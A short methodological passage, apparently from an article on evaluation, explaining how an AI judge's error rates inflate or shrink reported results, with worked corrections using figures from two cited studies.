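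Checking an automated grader against human labels can change a reported result considerably. Xie and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash review 51,583 items from their rubrics, and it flagged 2.0% as invalid. Two authors labelled 100 items and agreed with Gemini on 92 of them. If those items were typical, Gemini had flagged about two of them, so at least six of the eight disagreements were over items that it passed and the authors rejected. By the authors' labels, between 6% and 10% of the items were invalid, three to five times the reported rate.

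A judge's errors also shrink the reported differences between models. If *s* and *f* are the same for two models, the gap between their reported rates is the true gap multiplied by *s* − *f*. On average, Lee, Kim and colleagues' judge rejected 38.5% of rationales from untrained models and 20.7% from models trained on varied rationales. With the error rates from their 300 fresh rationales (*s* = 0.69, *f* = 0.12), the corrected rates are about 46% and 15%, and the gap grows from 18 points to 31. The 46% could easily be off by 14 points and the 15% by seven, mainly because the sample contained only 29 rationales that people had rejected. The correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both groups. The researchers don't report them separately, and if they differ, some of the gap could come from the judge.
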